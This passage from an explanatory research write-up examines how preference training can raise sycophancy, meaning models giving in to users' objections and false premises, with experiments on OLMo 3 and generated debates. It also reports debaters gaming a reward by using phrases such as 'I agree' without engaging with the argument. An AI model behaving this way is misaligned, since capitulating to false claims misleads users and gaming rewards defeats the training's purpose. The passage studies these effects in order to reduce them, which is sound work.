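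$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

Anything the preferred model does more often than the rejected one earns a positive reward, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and OLMo 3 learned this difference along with the others. Training on these pairs with the original labels raised OLMo 3's rate of giving in from 12% to 35%. When the labels were swapped, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

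When the experiment was repeated with 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

OLMo 3's preference data seems to favour candour, but the model trained on it still gives in. A judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a simpler theory, that preference training makes a model more sycophantic when agreeable answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, but this doesn't seem to explain OLMo 3's behaviour.

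Filtering didn't help either. The researchers removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, choosing those that most resembled the change in the model's behaviour, but the model still gave in about as often. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase in giving in. So a generated dialogue is probably safer as ordinary training text than as one side of a preference pair. Another precaution is to use models that give in at similar rates to write both sides of a pair.

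The debates of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues partly meet that condition, because the two replies in a pair come from the same model, but the model wrote them under different instructions. In the resistance pairs, the preferred reply will often come from a model told never to change its answer, and the rejected reply from one told to defer. Training on those pairs alone could teach the model the difference between the two instructions, which would be another reason it overcorrects. In a balanced set, the two kinds of pair push the model in opposite directions. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the debates for this effect.

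In DuET-PD, GPT-4o mini wrote the preferred replies to the user's arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rejected ones. On safety questions, GPT-4o mini abandoned 24% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 94%. Some of the improvement in Tan, Chin and colleagues' trained model may have come from this difference between the two models rather than from the content of the arguments.

### Generated debates in place of human threads

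These experiments weaken the fourth link of the hypothesis, that later training doesn't make up for lost replies. A few thousand artificial exchanges changed how models respond to factual challenges, just as a few thousand correction examples reduced the blind spot for a model's own errors. In both cases, so little training may work only because the models had already learned from web text.

Unlike people on a forum, models in generated debates also have to be told to disagree, and they may stop arguing as soon as it no longer earns them reward. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the debaters began to ignore one another's reasoning and give only their final answers. Rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" fixed this. However, a model can earn that reward by using the phrases without responding to anything the other side said.

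Human threads, by contrast, are full of reasons but seldom show who was right. Every preference pair in the trivia debates depends on an answer key. The method would suit Ana's question about pasta, because anyone can look up the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres. It would not suit the ChangeMyView argument about whether tontines should be legal, because the scoring formula would have no correct answers to count.
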